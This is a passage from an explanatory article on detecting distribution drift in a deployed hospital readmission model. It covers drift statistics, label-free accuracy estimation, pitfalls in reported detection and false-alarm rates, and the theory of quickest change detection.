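Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. PSI has no such limit, and *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that a single bin can dominate it. Karasan and Hekimoğlu show that when there is no drift, Jensen–Shannon divergence follows the same chi-square distribution as PSI, but scaled to one-eighth the size. Its value for the ages in the table is 0.017, so a monitor that kept the PSI threshold of 0.2 would miss all but very large changes.

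An alarm may reflect a change in the records rather than in the people, as with the hospital's creatinine units. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a new lender that runs a credit check on everyone for marketing. A scorecard that counts recent credit enquiries would then rate every customer as riskier, although no one's risk has changed.

### Comparing whole records

Tests that check one input at a time can miss a change in how inputs relate to each other. Suppose the oldest patients used to have the most earlier admissions and now have the fewest. The distributions of age and of earlier admissions could each stay the same, and neither KS nor PSI would detect the change.

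Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares complete records. It needs a kernel, a function k that measures how similar two records are. The common Gaussian kernel is

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/(2σ²))

where ‖a − b‖ is the distance between the records and σ sets the scale. If age were the only input and σ were 10 years, patients aged 70 and 80 would have a similarity of 0.61, and patients aged 70 and 90 a similarity of 0.14. The squared MMD is

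MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is zero if the two distributions are identical, and grows as old and new patients resemble their own group more than the other. To set a threshold, software pools the records, splits them at random into groups of the original sizes and recomputes MMD, typically hundreds of times. An alarm at the 5% level means the real split gave a larger value than 95% of the random ones.

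The result depends heavily on σ, because all patients look alike when it is much too large and every patient looks unique when it is much too small. The inputs also need comparable scales, or a laboratory value in the hundreds will outweigh a count of earlier admissions.

A classifier can learn for itself which differences matter. The steps are:

1. Label reference cases 0 and recent cases 1, using equal numbers of each.
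2. Train a classifier on half of them to tell old from new.
3. Test it on the other half.
4. Raise an alarm if it does better than guessing.

With 200 old and 200 new patients, the test half contains 200 cases. Guessing gets 50% of them right on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so accuracy above about 56% is significant at the 5% level. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) instead uses a fixed limit, an AUROC of 0.6. As with a fixed PSI threshold, the false-alarm rate then depends on sample size. When there is no drift, the AUROC exceeds 0.6 less than 1% of the time with 100 old and 100 new patients in the test half, but about 11% of the time with 25 of each.

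The classifier must not be given a date, a running record number or anything else that always increases with time. Oda (2026) notes in *What Changed?* that such an input lets the classifier separate any two periods even if nothing else has changed. In Oda's tests on generated streams, a classifier of this kind detected a covariate shift after 1,000 cases but missed every pure concept drift.

### Watching the model's outputs

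The hospital can also apply KS or PSI to the model's risk scores. This replaces many tests with one and ignores changes in inputs that the model barely uses. Counting the patients flagged is even simpler. If the model normally flags 20% of patients, a month with 200 discharges should produce about 40 flags, with a standard deviation of 5.7. A month with 55 flags would be worth investigating.

The average score is a weaker signal of drift than the full distribution of scores. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe two attributes that change at the same time, one raising predicted risk and the other lowering it, so the average can stay the same while the population changes considerably.

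Another signal is confidence, the probability that the model assigns to its prediction. If a patient's predicted risk of readmission is 10%, the model predicts no readmission with 90% confidence. Average confidence falls when more patients have predicted risks near 50%, as may happen with unfamiliar cases. But a model can be wrong with high confidence. After the laboratory's change of units, creatinine values 88 times too high could push many predicted risks close to 100%, which would raise average confidence.

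Another check uses a student model, a second and usually simpler model that the hospital trains to reproduce the deployed model's predictions on reference data. The hospital then records how often the two models disagree on new patients. Because the deployed model's predictions serve as the "correct" answers, the check needs no outcomes. Each disagreement counts as 1 and each agreement as 0, so the hospital can feed the results into ADWIN, Page-Hinkley or any other error-based detector. If the student disagrees on 4% of reference patients and 9% of new ones, the new patients probably include kinds that the student saw rarely or never in training. The deployed model may have seen just as few of these patients but may still handle them well, so disagreement is only indirect evidence of error.

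### Estimating accuracy without labels

A hospital usually cares more about how many errors the model now makes than about whether the patients have changed. Several methods estimate the number of errors, but each relies on an assumption that the new data alone cannot confirm.

| Method | Estimate for new cases | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence-based estimation | Errors expected from the predicted probabilities | Probabilities are calibrated on the new cases |
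| Difference of confidences | Old accuracy minus the fall in average confidence | The gap between confidence and accuracy is unchanged |
| Average thresholded confidence | Share of cases below a confidence threshold, as the error rate | The share below the old threshold still equals the error rate |
| Two-model disagreement | Share of cases on which two trained versions differ, as the error rate | Disagreement is as common as error on the new cases |
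| Importance weighting | Old error rate, reweighted to the new mix of cases | P(y\|x) is unchanged, and the old data include every kind of new case |

Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) is part of the open-source library NannyML. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) sets out the calculation. If p is a patient's predicted risk, the expected counts are:

- correct flags: the sum of p over flagged patients
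- false flags: the sum of 1 − p over flagged patients
- missed readmissions: the sum of p over unflagged patients
- correct non-flags: the sum of 1 − p over unflagged patients

In the earlier example of 50 flagged patients at 60% risk and 50 unflagged patients at 20%, CBPE estimates 20 false flags and 10 missed readmissions, or 70% accuracy. If concept drift doubles the true risk in the unflagged group to 40%, the model will miss 20 readmissions and its accuracy will fall to 60%. CBPE's estimate will stay at 70% because the predicted risks haven't changed. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* finds that CBPE typically overestimates performance under concept drift, and that newer extensions don't fix this.

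CBPE can also fail under covariate shift. Suppose the model gives every knee and hip patient a 20% risk of returning, when the true risks are 10% for knees and 30% for hips. In an equal mix, the predictions are right on average. If the hospital then stops treating knees, 30% of the remaining patients return but the model still predicts 20%, even though P(y|x) hasn't changed for either group. The probabilities must therefore be right for each kind of patient whose share may change, not just on average across the old data.

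Difference of confidences corrects for consistent overconfidence. If a model had an average confidence of 94% and an accuracy of 90% on old data, and its average confidence falls to 91% on new data, the method estimates an accuracy of 87%.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, introduced average thresholded confidence (ATC), which works in three steps:

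1. Compute the model's confidence for a set of old cases with known outcomes that were not used in training.
2. Find the threshold t at which the share of cases with confidence below t equals the error rate.
3. Estimate the error rate on new cases as the share with confidence below t.

The model made 240 errors on last year's 2,400 discharges, so t lies just above the confidence of the 240th least certain prediction, say 58%. If 30 of this month's 200 predictions fall below 58%, the estimated error rate is 15%. The 30 patients needn't be the ones the model gets wrong, because only the total has to match. Garg and colleagues also tried a version that uses entropy, another measure of uncertainty, instead of confidence. For a model with two possible outcomes, both versions rank cases in the same order and give the same estimate.

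In Garg and colleagues' tests on image and text models, ATC was usually the most accurate method. On new photographs of the kinds of object in ImageNet, the entropy version's estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. The errors were much larger when the new images showed subtypes absent from the training data, such as unfamiliar kinds of animal. On one such set, ATC was off by 11 points and average confidence by 26. The hospital's hip unit also brings in a new kind of patient, and an error of 11 points would hide a rise in the error rate from 10% to 16%. The tests did not include hospital records, so the error there could be quite different.

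Two-model disagreement requires the hospital to train the same kind of model twice from different random starting points. It fails if both models make the same mistakes. In the same tests, its estimates were off by 5 to 6 points on the ImageNet photographs but by 24 points on handwritten and house-number digits.

Importance weighting starts from known errors on old cases. In the earlier example, the model erred on 5% of short-stay patients and 25% of long-stay patients, and the long-stay share doubled from 25% to 50%. Each old long-stay patient now gets a weight of 0.50/0.25 = 2, and each short-stay patient a weight of 0.50/0.75 = 0.67. The estimated error rate is

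0.25 × 2 × 25% + 0.75 × 0.67 × 5% = 15%

With many inputs, the hospital has to estimate these weights, often using a classifier that separates old data from new. A few patients with very large weights can make the result unstable. Under label shift, the weights depend on the outcome instead. Garg and colleagues give an example in which the two assumptions produce different error estimates for the same new inputs, so the hospital has to know which kind of shift it faces.

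*Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) lists two further approaches. One predicts accuracy from the distance between datasets, but needs labelled examples of other shifts to learn how distance relates to accuracy. The other gives the model a second task whose correct answers are available immediately, and uses its accuracy on that task as a guide to its accuracy on the main one.

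None of these methods separates a change in patients from a fault in the data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* estimates the effect of each by reproducing it on old cases with known outcomes. For the creatinine fault, the hospital would multiply last year's values by 88, run the model again and count the errors. It could then reweight the same records to match the current patients and compare the results with and without the fault to see how much a repair would help. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved estimates of current performance and of the gain from repairs. The method depends on identifying the fault correctly.

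### Detecting only harmful drift

Some recent detectors aim to raise an alarm only when a shift does harm. Several build on Detectron, a 2023 method that trains new classifiers to agree with the deployed model on old data but disagree with it on the new batch. This is hard when the old data determine the right predictions for the new cases. Easy disagreement therefore means that the old data offer little guidance and the model's predictions on the batch are less trustworthy. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) recommends Detectron for batches of fewer than 100 cases.

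Detectron needs the training data and fresh training for each batch. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, avoid both with a method called D3M. The final layer of their model holds a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single set, so software can quickly draw many plausible variants of the model. Monitoring then works as follows:

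1. Take a batch of old cases that played no part in training.
2. Draw many variants and find the one that disagrees most often with the main model on this batch.
3. Record its disagreement rate, and repeat with many old batches.
4. Compute the same maximum for each new batch, and raise an alarm if it exceeds, say, 95% of the recorded rates.

In tests where the model was known to perform worse on the new data, the best detection method varied by dataset. On a heart-disease dataset, a classifier trained to tell old data from new detected the shift 98% of the time, using 50 patients from other hospitals and a permitted false alarm rate of 10%. D3M detected it 69% of the time, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs. On a newly collected set of small photographs, the same kind of classifier detected the shift only 4% of the time, compared with 74% for D3M. D3M also raised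 few alarms on several years of hospital admissions during which a mortality model's performance barely changed.

D3M counts a model as deteriorating only if the inputs have changed as well, so its guarantees don't cover a case like the heart-failure programme. A similar limit applies to the method of Amoukou and colleagues (2024), which *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* summarises. They train a second model to estimate the first one's errors and watch for a rise in the estimates. The second model learns from old cases which inputs tend to produce errors, so it can miss errors that concept drift creates on other inputs.

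Prinster and colleagues (2025) use conformal test martingales, which work like a running bet that something has changed. The software ranks each new case by how unusual it is compared with earlier ones. Without drift, every rank is equally likely, so no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the stake ever grows 100-fold is at most 1%. The hospital can therefore check after every patient without accumulating false alarms. Prinster and colleagues add weights that adapt to mild covariate shifts, so the stake grows mainly when a shift is harmful. Oda re-implemented the method with one bet on the inputs and another on scores that measure how poorly the model's predictions fit the outcomes. Only the bet on inputs can run before outcomes are known.

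A few true labels can correct a label-free estimate. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a small set of true labels with artificial labels that a second model supplies for all cases. Suppose the artificial labels imply that an X-ray model errs on 8% of 1,000 images. A radiologist checks a random 50 and finds that the true error rate on these is 4 percentage points higher than the artificial labels imply, so the corrected estimate is 12%. The method raises an alarm only when a cautious lower bound on the current error rate exceeds an upper bound on the original rate by more than a chosen tolerance. This limits false alarms even if the artificial labels are poor, although poor labels make real drift harder to detect. The method suits X-rays, which a radiologist can label the same day, better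 than readmissions, where nobody can shorten the wait for labels.

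## Which detection rates mean something

If a company offers a hospital a drift detector with "a 90% detection rate", the detector could be excellent or useless, depending on which alarms the company counted as detections and how many other alarms it left out.

### Scoring alarms against known drifts

Testing a detector requires drifts that begin at known points and a detection window after the start of each drift. An alarm counts as correct if it falls within a window. Cerqueira and colleagues call an alarm inside a window a true positive (TP) and an alarm outside every window a false positive (FP). A drift with no alarm in its window is a false negative (FN).

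Suppose the company tested its detector on 20 simulated years of hospital records, with one check a month, ten drifts and a detection window of three months. The detector raised 30 alarms. Sixteen fell inside windows, two for each of eight drifts, and the other 14 were false. The usual measures are:

- **Precision**, the share of alarms that are correct: TP/(TP + FP) = 16/30, or 53%.
- **Recall**, the share of drifts found: TP/(TP + FN) = 16/18, or 89%.
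- **Episode recall**, which counts each drift once: 8/10, or 80%.
- **Missed-detection ratio**, the share of drifts not found: 2/10, or 20%.
- **F1**, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.53 × 0.89/(0.53 + 0.89), or 0.67.
- **Detection delay**, the average time from the start of a drift to its first correct alarm: say, 1.5 months.
- **Normalised delay**, the detection delay divided by the longest delay allowed: 1.5/3, or 0.5.

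The recall formula adds the number of alarms to the number of drifts, so a second alarm for the same drift raises the score. Episode recall avoids this problem, and "recall" below means episode recall unless otherwise stated.

Delay is averaged over detected drifts only. If the company raised the alarm threshold, the detector might find only the four largest drifts, each after one month. Its normalised delay would then improve from 0.5 to 0.33, even though it would miss six drifts instead of two. Cerqueira and colleagues therefore advise reading normalised delay together with episode recall.

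An average can also hide a few very long delays. For settings such as intensive care, where rescue is possible only for a limited time, *Statistical Surveillance. Optimality and Methods* (Frisén, 2002) describes using the probability that the alarm comes within that time instead. By the same reasoning, a sensible detection window is the period in which an alarm still leaves time to act. If the hospital needs an alarm within three months to act in time, an alarm after six months should count as a miss.

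### Repeated alarms

The company's eight second alarms change its scores considerably, depending on how it treats them:

| Treatment of repeated alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each counts as correct | 53% | 89% | 0.67 |
| Ignored | 36% | 80% | 0.50 |
| Each counts as false | 27% | 80% | 0.40 |

Iovine and colleagues ignore them because they often come from the same period of poor performance. They found that earlier studies either did the same or counted them as false.

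The choice matters most for detectors that raise many alarms. In one test in *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026), a monitor raised 86 alarms for a single drift. The monitored model was made of many decision trees and replaced its weaker ones. Each new tree started with too little training and caused a burst of errors, which the monitor flagged as drift. If all 86 alarms had fallen inside the detection window, counting every alarm as correct would give a precision of 100%, while counting only the first as correct would give about 1%. Ignoring repeats is reasonable for measuring how many drifts a detector finds, but someone has to read every alarm, so the hospital should still ask for the total number.

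### Recall without looking at the data

A detector can achieve 100% recall without examining any data. If it raises an alarm every 100 cases and the detection window is 100 cases long, one alarm always falls inside the window. With one drift per 10,000 cases, it detects every drift, but its precision is 1%. If the window is 1,000 cases long instead, ten alarms fall inside it. Precision rises to 10% if each counts as correct, and normalised delay (delay divided by window length) falls from about 0.5 to 0.05, although the detector has not changed.

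False alarms from real detectors can inflate recall in the same way. If they occur at random, once every A cases on average, the chance that at least one falls within a window of W cases is 1 − e^(−W/A). A chart with one false alarm per 400 cases would therefore "detect" 99.8% of drifts within 2,500 cases even if drift had no effect on it. Cerqueira and colleagues allowed a delay of 2,500 cases on four of their seven datasets, which would be more than a year of discharges at the hospital.

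One detector of this kind in their results is GMA, a control chart based on a moving average. It found 97–100% of the drifts they injected into real data, but its precision was only 5–8%. Given the lengths of the datasets and windows, alarms scattered at random would have an average precision of roughly 5% for abrupt drifts and 11% for gradual ones, so GMA's alarms were little or no better than random ones as a guide to when drift occurred. The random figure is higher for gradual drifts because the window covers the whole transition as well as the allowed delay, and so is twice as long in these tests. This also means that recall for abrupt and gradual drifts is not directly comparable.

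Komorniczak (2026), in *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, describes two measures that don't use a window. D1 is the average distance from each alarm to the nearest drift, and D2 is the average distance from each drift to the nearest alarm. The detector that raises an alarm every 100 cases has a good D2 of 25 cases but a poor D1 of about 2,500. D2 can also reward an alarm that comes just before a drift, even though that alarm cannot have detected it.

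### Combining the measures in one score

F1 ignores how late a detection comes within the window. An older composite metric, the mean time ratio, includes this delay. It is the average time between false alarms divided by the average detection delay, multiplied by the share of drifts detected. The ratio is undefined for a detector with fewer than two false alarms, so a perfect detector can't be scored. It can also give a high score to a detector that misses most drifts. On one generated stream in Iovine and colleagues' tests, DDM had the highest ratio of three detectors because its false alarms were so rare, even though it missed about 70% of the drifts.

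Iovine and colleagues propose a replacement that always lies between 0 and 1:

M1 = recall × (1 − share of false alarms) × (1 − normalised delay)

Repeated alarms don't count, so the middle term is precision. The company's detector scores 0.80 × 0.36 × 0.5, or about 0.15. A detector that finds no drifts scores zero.

M1 still depends on the window. A detector that always raises an alarm 100 cases after a drift gets 0.5 for the last term with a window of 200 cases and 0.9 with a window of 1,000. Very different detectors can also get the same score. With equal delays, a detector with 90% recall and 30% precision has the same M1 as one with 30% recall and 90% precision. The first would suit a hospital that can easily check alarms, and the second would suit a hospital where each alarm takes a tool out of use. Iovine and colleagues report the three parts separately for this reason, and a buyer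 should look at those first.

### Why "accuracy" has no fixed meaning

An ordinary classifier also has true negatives, the cases it correctly leaves unflagged. Cerqueira and colleagues point out that a drift detector has no natural equivalent, because a continuous stream contains infinitely many moments without drift.

Suppose the detector raises one false alarm during a year without drift. Its accuracy is 92% if the hospital counts months (11 of 12 correct), 99.7% if it counts days, and 99.96% if it counts patients. A detector that never raised an alarm would score 100% on all three. The hospital can count true negatives once it fixes a schedule of checks, but the resulting accuracy applies only to that schedule. Some papers instead report the accuracy of a model that is retrained after every alarm, which Komorniczak found to be an unreliable guide to how well the detector detects drift.

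### Four kinds of false alarm rate

"False alarm rate" can also mean several things. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) defines it as the probability of an alarm at a single test when nothing has changed. Singh counts the days with a false alarm in a 30-day month. Cerqueira and colleagues divide false alarms by the number of cases, whereas Iovine and colleagues divide them by the number of alarms, leaving out repeats. The company could therefore describe its 14 false alarms in any of these ways:

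| Denominator | Calculation | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly checks outside detection windows | 14/210 | 6.7% |
| Years | 14/20 | 0.7 a year |
| Patients, at 200 a month | 14/48,000 | 0.29 per 1,000 |
| Alarms, ignoring repeats | 14/22 | 64% |

Provost (2001), in *Activity Monitoring*, recommends counting false alarms per unit of time. This is also the most useful measure for a hospital that has to assign staff to investigate the alarms.

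Even then, the average time to a false alarm can mislead. A detector could have a 99% chance of raising a false alarm at the first patient and otherwise stay silent until about the millionth, which would make its average 10,000 patients. Frisén uses a scheme of this type to prove that a detector can meet any target for that average and react almost immediately to a change present at the start, yet be useless for later changes. The chance of a false alarm in the first year is more informative. At this hospital, it is about 21% for a detector whose false alarms occur at random, once per 10,000 patients on average.

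### How often drift occurs

A detector's precision in a simulated test depends on the share of runs in which the researchers introduce drift. Suppose a detector has 90% recall and raises false alarms on 5% of runs without drift. If half of 1,000 runs contain drift, it raises 450 correct alarms and 25 false ones, so its precision is about 95%.

Now suppose that harmful drift occurs in 2% of the hospital's months, or about once every four years. In 1,000 months, the detector raises 18 correct alarms and 980 × 0.05 = 49 false ones. Its precision is 18/67, or about 27%. With recall r, a false alarm probability f per check and drift in a share b of checks, the general formula is

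precision = r × b/(r × b + f × (1 − b))

| Share of checks with drift | Precision if f = 5% | Precision if f = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% |
| 10% | 67% | 91% |
| 2% | 27% | 65% |
| 0.5% | 8% | 31% |

At a 2% frequency, raising recall from 90% to 100% would lift precision only from 27% to 29%. Reducing false alarms from 5% to 1% of checks would lift it to 65%. The 2% is an assumption. A hospital will rarely know the true frequency, so it should try several values.

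The same problem affects other alarms for rare events. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considers a computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intruders. If a detector flagged all 20 of these, along with just one in every 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms would still be false. Axelsson expects security staff to learn to ignore a system whose alarms are usually wrong.

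Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, make this argument about hospital scores that predict when a patient is about to deteriorate, which happens on about 2% of patient-days. If a score catches 99% of these events, raising the share of stable patients it wrongly flags from 1% to 4% cuts its precision from 67% to about 33%. They recommend reporting recall together with precision, the number of alarms per unit of time, or the number of patients staff must evaluate to find one true case. That last number is 1 divided by precision, so the hospital in the 2% example would investigate 3.7 drift alarms for each real one. Low precision can be acceptable if each check is quick and a missed event is serious. Romero-Brufau and colleagues also warn that staff forget how to respond if alarms are too rare.

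### Many inputs, checked every day

Frequent checks multiply false alarms. If the hospital runs the earlier example's 14 independent tests every day instead of every month, still at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is

1 − 0.95^14 = 51%

The hospital would have a false alarm on about 15 days a month. Related inputs tend to raise alarms together, which brings the daily chance of a false alarm closer to 5%. A Bonferroni correction, which tests each input at about 0.36%, also holds that chance to about 5%, but this still means 18 days with false alarms a year. To have only one such day a year, the hospital would need to test each input at about 0.02%, and it would detect real changes later.

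Singh ran this kind of monitor on 14 inputs from a census dataset for 30 days without drift. With 50 cases a day, PSI raised an alarm every day. This fits the earlier estimate that PSI exceeds its usual threshold by chance about 35% of the time with such small batches, because 14 independent inputs would then produce an alarm on 99.8% of days. For KS, Singh reports an average of 0.4 alarm days in 30, both with and without a Bonferroni correction, whereas 14 independent tests at the uncorrected 5% level would produce about 15. Relationships among the inputs and ties between values could lower the count, but a correction should still make some difference. The KS counts are therefore weak evidence that an uncorrected monitor would rarely raise false alarms.

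### How much a small test can establish

Suppose the detector finds all ten drifts in a test. A detector with a true recall of p does so with probability p^10, which equals 5% when p is 0.741. The result therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the true recall is above about 74%. If the detector finds nine of the ten, this lower bound falls to 61%. Showing that recall is above 90% with the same confidence requires at least 29 drifts, all of them detected.

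The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, Zhu and Chang (2026) tested a method for finding faults in a simulated decision system. The method raised no false alarms on 20 fault-free components, which they report as a true false-alarm rate below 13.9%, not as zero. If false alarms occur at random over time, a year without any is compatible with a true rate of up to three a year.

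These limits assume independent trials. *KAISEN* (2026) describes a monitor for clinical risk models that found 40 of 48 injected shifts and raised 27 false alarms. The 48 runs came from three random seeds (the starting numbers for the simulation), with 16 runs each. The monitor detected 15, 9 and 16 shifts in the three groups of runs, and all 27 false alarms came from the third group. The overall recall of 83% therefore describes none of the groups well. The monitor would miss nearly half the shifts at a hospital whose patients resembled the second group, and would raise false alarms at one whose patients resembled the third. The test provides closer to three observations than 48 for predicting performance at a new hospital.

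### What counts as "no drift"

A false alarm is an alarm raised when there is no drift, so which alarms count as false depends on which data the test treats as unchanged. In Zhu and Chang's simulation, a separate drift detector raised an alarm on 29 of the 45 batches in which they had planted no faults. That is a false alarm rate of 64% if all 45 batches count as unchanged.

The batches came from three levels of demand, with 15 batches each, and the detector's reference data came only from the medium level. The detector raised alarms on all 15 batches at low demand, none at medium demand and 14 at high demand. Low and high demand differed from the reference, so those 29 alarms were correct detections of drift. Because the detector raised no false alarms on the 15 medium-demand batches, we can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below 18%.

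The 29 alarms were correct for the purpose Zhu and Chang intended, which was to prompt an update of the reference data, but all 29 would have been false alarms in a monitor meant to detect faults. The hospital's hip unit creates the same ambiguity, because an alarm about older patients correctly signals covariate shift but counts as false if the hospital wants alarms only for harmful drift. Zhu and Chang conclude that every alarm rate should come with a description of the reference distribution.

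Slow drift makes "no change" even harder to define. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) gives the example of a quantity whose average rises steadily from 0 to 10. Wherever a detector splits the record in two, the averages of the two parts differ by about 5, half the full rise. A later split brings the newer part closer to the current distribution but takes the older part further from the original one. In an ageing population, no two months have exactly the same age distribution, so strictly speaking no alarm about age is ever false. A tolerance makes the definition usable. The hospital might, for example, count only a rise of more than three percentage points in the error rate as harmful drift, then check past alarms against outcomes once the labels arrive.

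### The figures a usable claim needs

A claim about harm avoided would also need evidence of what staff do after an alarm. For a claim about detection alone, the company should supply at least the following, all for the same settings of the same monitor:

| Figure | Example |
|---|---|
| The change tested, and the reference data | Error rate rises overnight from 10% to 20%; reference is last year's 2,400 discharges |
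| Recall, with the detection window and the number of independent drifts | 34 of 40 within three months; true recall above 72% with 95% confidence |
| Delay, with missed drifts included | Half of all 40 drifts found within nine weeks, including the 30-day wait for labels |
| False alarms per year from the whole monitor, with the length of the test | 3 in ten years without drift; true rate below 0.8 a year with 95% confidence |
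| Expected precision, with the assumed frequency of drift | 41% if harmful drift occurs once every four years |

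## What theory guarantees and what it rules out

A theorem can cover every possible detector, which no experiment can do. But its conclusions hold for a hospital only if the hospital's data meet the theorem's assumptions, and often they don't.

### The trade-off between false alarms and delay

A hospital can make false alarms rarer by requiring more evidence before each alarm, but then it has to wait longer for real ones. In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden worked out how much longer. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, explain the result. If false alarms are γ cases apart on average, and γ is large, the shortest achievable delay is approximately

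ln(γ)/D

Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the old. It measures how much evidence of the change an average case provides. For an error rate that rises from 10% to 20%,

D = 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) = 0.0444

D is also the average amount that each patient added to the CUSUM in the earlier example. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that a detector has to collect ln(γ) units of evidence and gets D units per case. With γ = 10,000, the formula gives a delay of 207 patients, the same as in that example.

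Detection delay grows with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds only ln(10)/0.0444, or 52 patients, to the delay. That is about eight days of discharges.

Lorden measured delay in the worst case, when the change comes at the least favourable time and follows the least favourable results. For CUSUM, this is when the sum is zero as the change begins. Lorden proved that CUSUM achieves a worst-case delay of ln(γ)/D as γ grows. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that, for any γ, no rule with the same average gap between false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. The proof assumes that cases are independent and that the hospital knows the error rates before and after the change.

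Other methods do better under other definitions of delay. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes a criterion that averages the delay over the results before the change instead of assuming the worst case. Variants of the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure come closer to the optimum under that criterion. This procedure adds up the evidence for every possible starting point of the change, whereas CUSUM uses only the starting point with the strongest evidence. In a comparison that Bartroff and Tartakovsky cite, CUSUM detected early changes faster and Shiryaev-Roberts detected late ones faster.

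Lorden's formula gives the shortest possible worst-case delay only in the limit of very rare false alarms, although *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* presents it as a bound that no detector can beat. The table compares the formula with the worst-case delay of a CUSUM tuned to each change, using a standard approximation that treats the sum as a continuous random path. False alarms are 10,000 patients apart on average.

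| Error rate after the change | Evidence per patient, D | Lorden's formula | Best CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0444 | 207 patients | 110 patients |
| 16% | 0.0172 | 530 | 240 |
| 13% | 0.0046 | 2,000 | 630 |
| 11% | 0.0005 | 17,000 | 2,300 |

The formula's value in the last row must be far too high, because a detector that ignored the data and raised alarms at random, once every 10,000 patients on average, would do better. Even so, small changes are hard to detect. Halving the rise from six percentage points to three cuts the evidence per patient to about a quarter. To detect a one-point rise, the best possible detector would need nearly a year of discharges, plus the 30-day wait for labels.

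The hospital usually won't know the new error rate in advance. Lorden also analysed a version of CUSUM that uses whichever new rate in a range best fits the data. As γ increases, its delay grows in the same way as when the new rate is known, but it needs a higher threshold.

Lorden's theorem also assumes a single jump. If the error rate instead rises by one percentage point a month, the CUSUM designed for a jump to 20% tends to fall until the rate passes 14.5%, so an alarm in the first four and a half months would depend on chance. By the end of that period, the model would have made about 20 more errors than usual.

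The average gap between false alarms can also mislead, as explained in the previous section. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) studies detectors that instead limit the chance of any false alarm during a monitoring period of fixed length. The shortest achievable detection delay grows with the logarithm of that length, so a ten-year guarantee needs only slightly more evidence than a one-year guarantee.

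### Monitoring that stays valid at every look

An ordinary test at the 5% level is designed for a single look at the data. If a hospital runs one each month on new discharges, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%.

A test martingale avoids this problem by treating the evidence as a bet. The hospital starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Each error multiplies the stake by 0.2/0.1 = 2, and each correct prediction multiplies it by 0.8/0.9 = 0.889. If the error rate is still 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.889 = 1, so the bet is fair.

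Ville's inequality limits the chance that the stake in a fair bet ever grows large. Suppose the hospital starts with a stake of 1 and stops betting as soon as it reaches 20. Stopping early doesn't make a fair bet profitable, so the expected stake on any later date is still 1. If q is the chance that the stake has reached 20 by then, the expected stake is at least 20q, so 20q ≤ 1 and q is at most 5%. This holds for any date, so the hospital can check after every patient and still have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

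The added delay in detecting a change depends on when the change occurs. If the error rate is 20% from the first patient, the stake reaches 20 after about 70 patients on average. An ordinary one-look test needs about as many patients for an 80% chance of detecting the change. But while the error rate is 10%, the stake usually shrinks. After 1,000 patients at that rate, it is typically around 10^−16, and a change then would take nearly 900 more patients to detect.

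Opening a new bet with every patient solves this problem. Lorden used this idea to analyse CUSUM, which in effect follows whichever bet is doing best. Some bet will eventually reach any threshold by chance, so the 5% lifetime limit no longer holds. The threshold still guarantees a minimum average time between false alarms, as in the earlier CUSUM example.

An e-process extends the idea to settings where "no drift" covers many possible distributions. Its expected value is at most 1 under all of them, whenever the hospital chooses to stop. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, start a new e-process with every case and add up their values. Without drift, the expected total when monitoring stops is at most the expected number of cases seen by then. If the alarm level is 10,000, the total at a false alarm is at least 10,000, so a false alarm takes at least 10,000 cases on average.

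Shin and colleagues demonstrate the method on the point margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the team's average margin had been −1 or lower. With false alarms at least 1,000 games apart on average, the method detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season. They also prove that the detection delay is close to the best possible for some classes of data in which extreme values are rare.

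These guarantees allow dependent cases, but the bet must be fair. For the hospital, this means that each patient's chance of an error, given all earlier results, must be no more than 10%. Clustered errors violate this condition even if the long-run rate is 10%, because one error makes the next more likely.

The conformal test martingales described earlier use bets on how unusual each case is compared with previous ones. They assume cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* calls this assumption fragile in healthcare, where cases are correlated over time, within sites and by treatment. A winter outbreak, for example, could make the stake grow even if the model still worked well.

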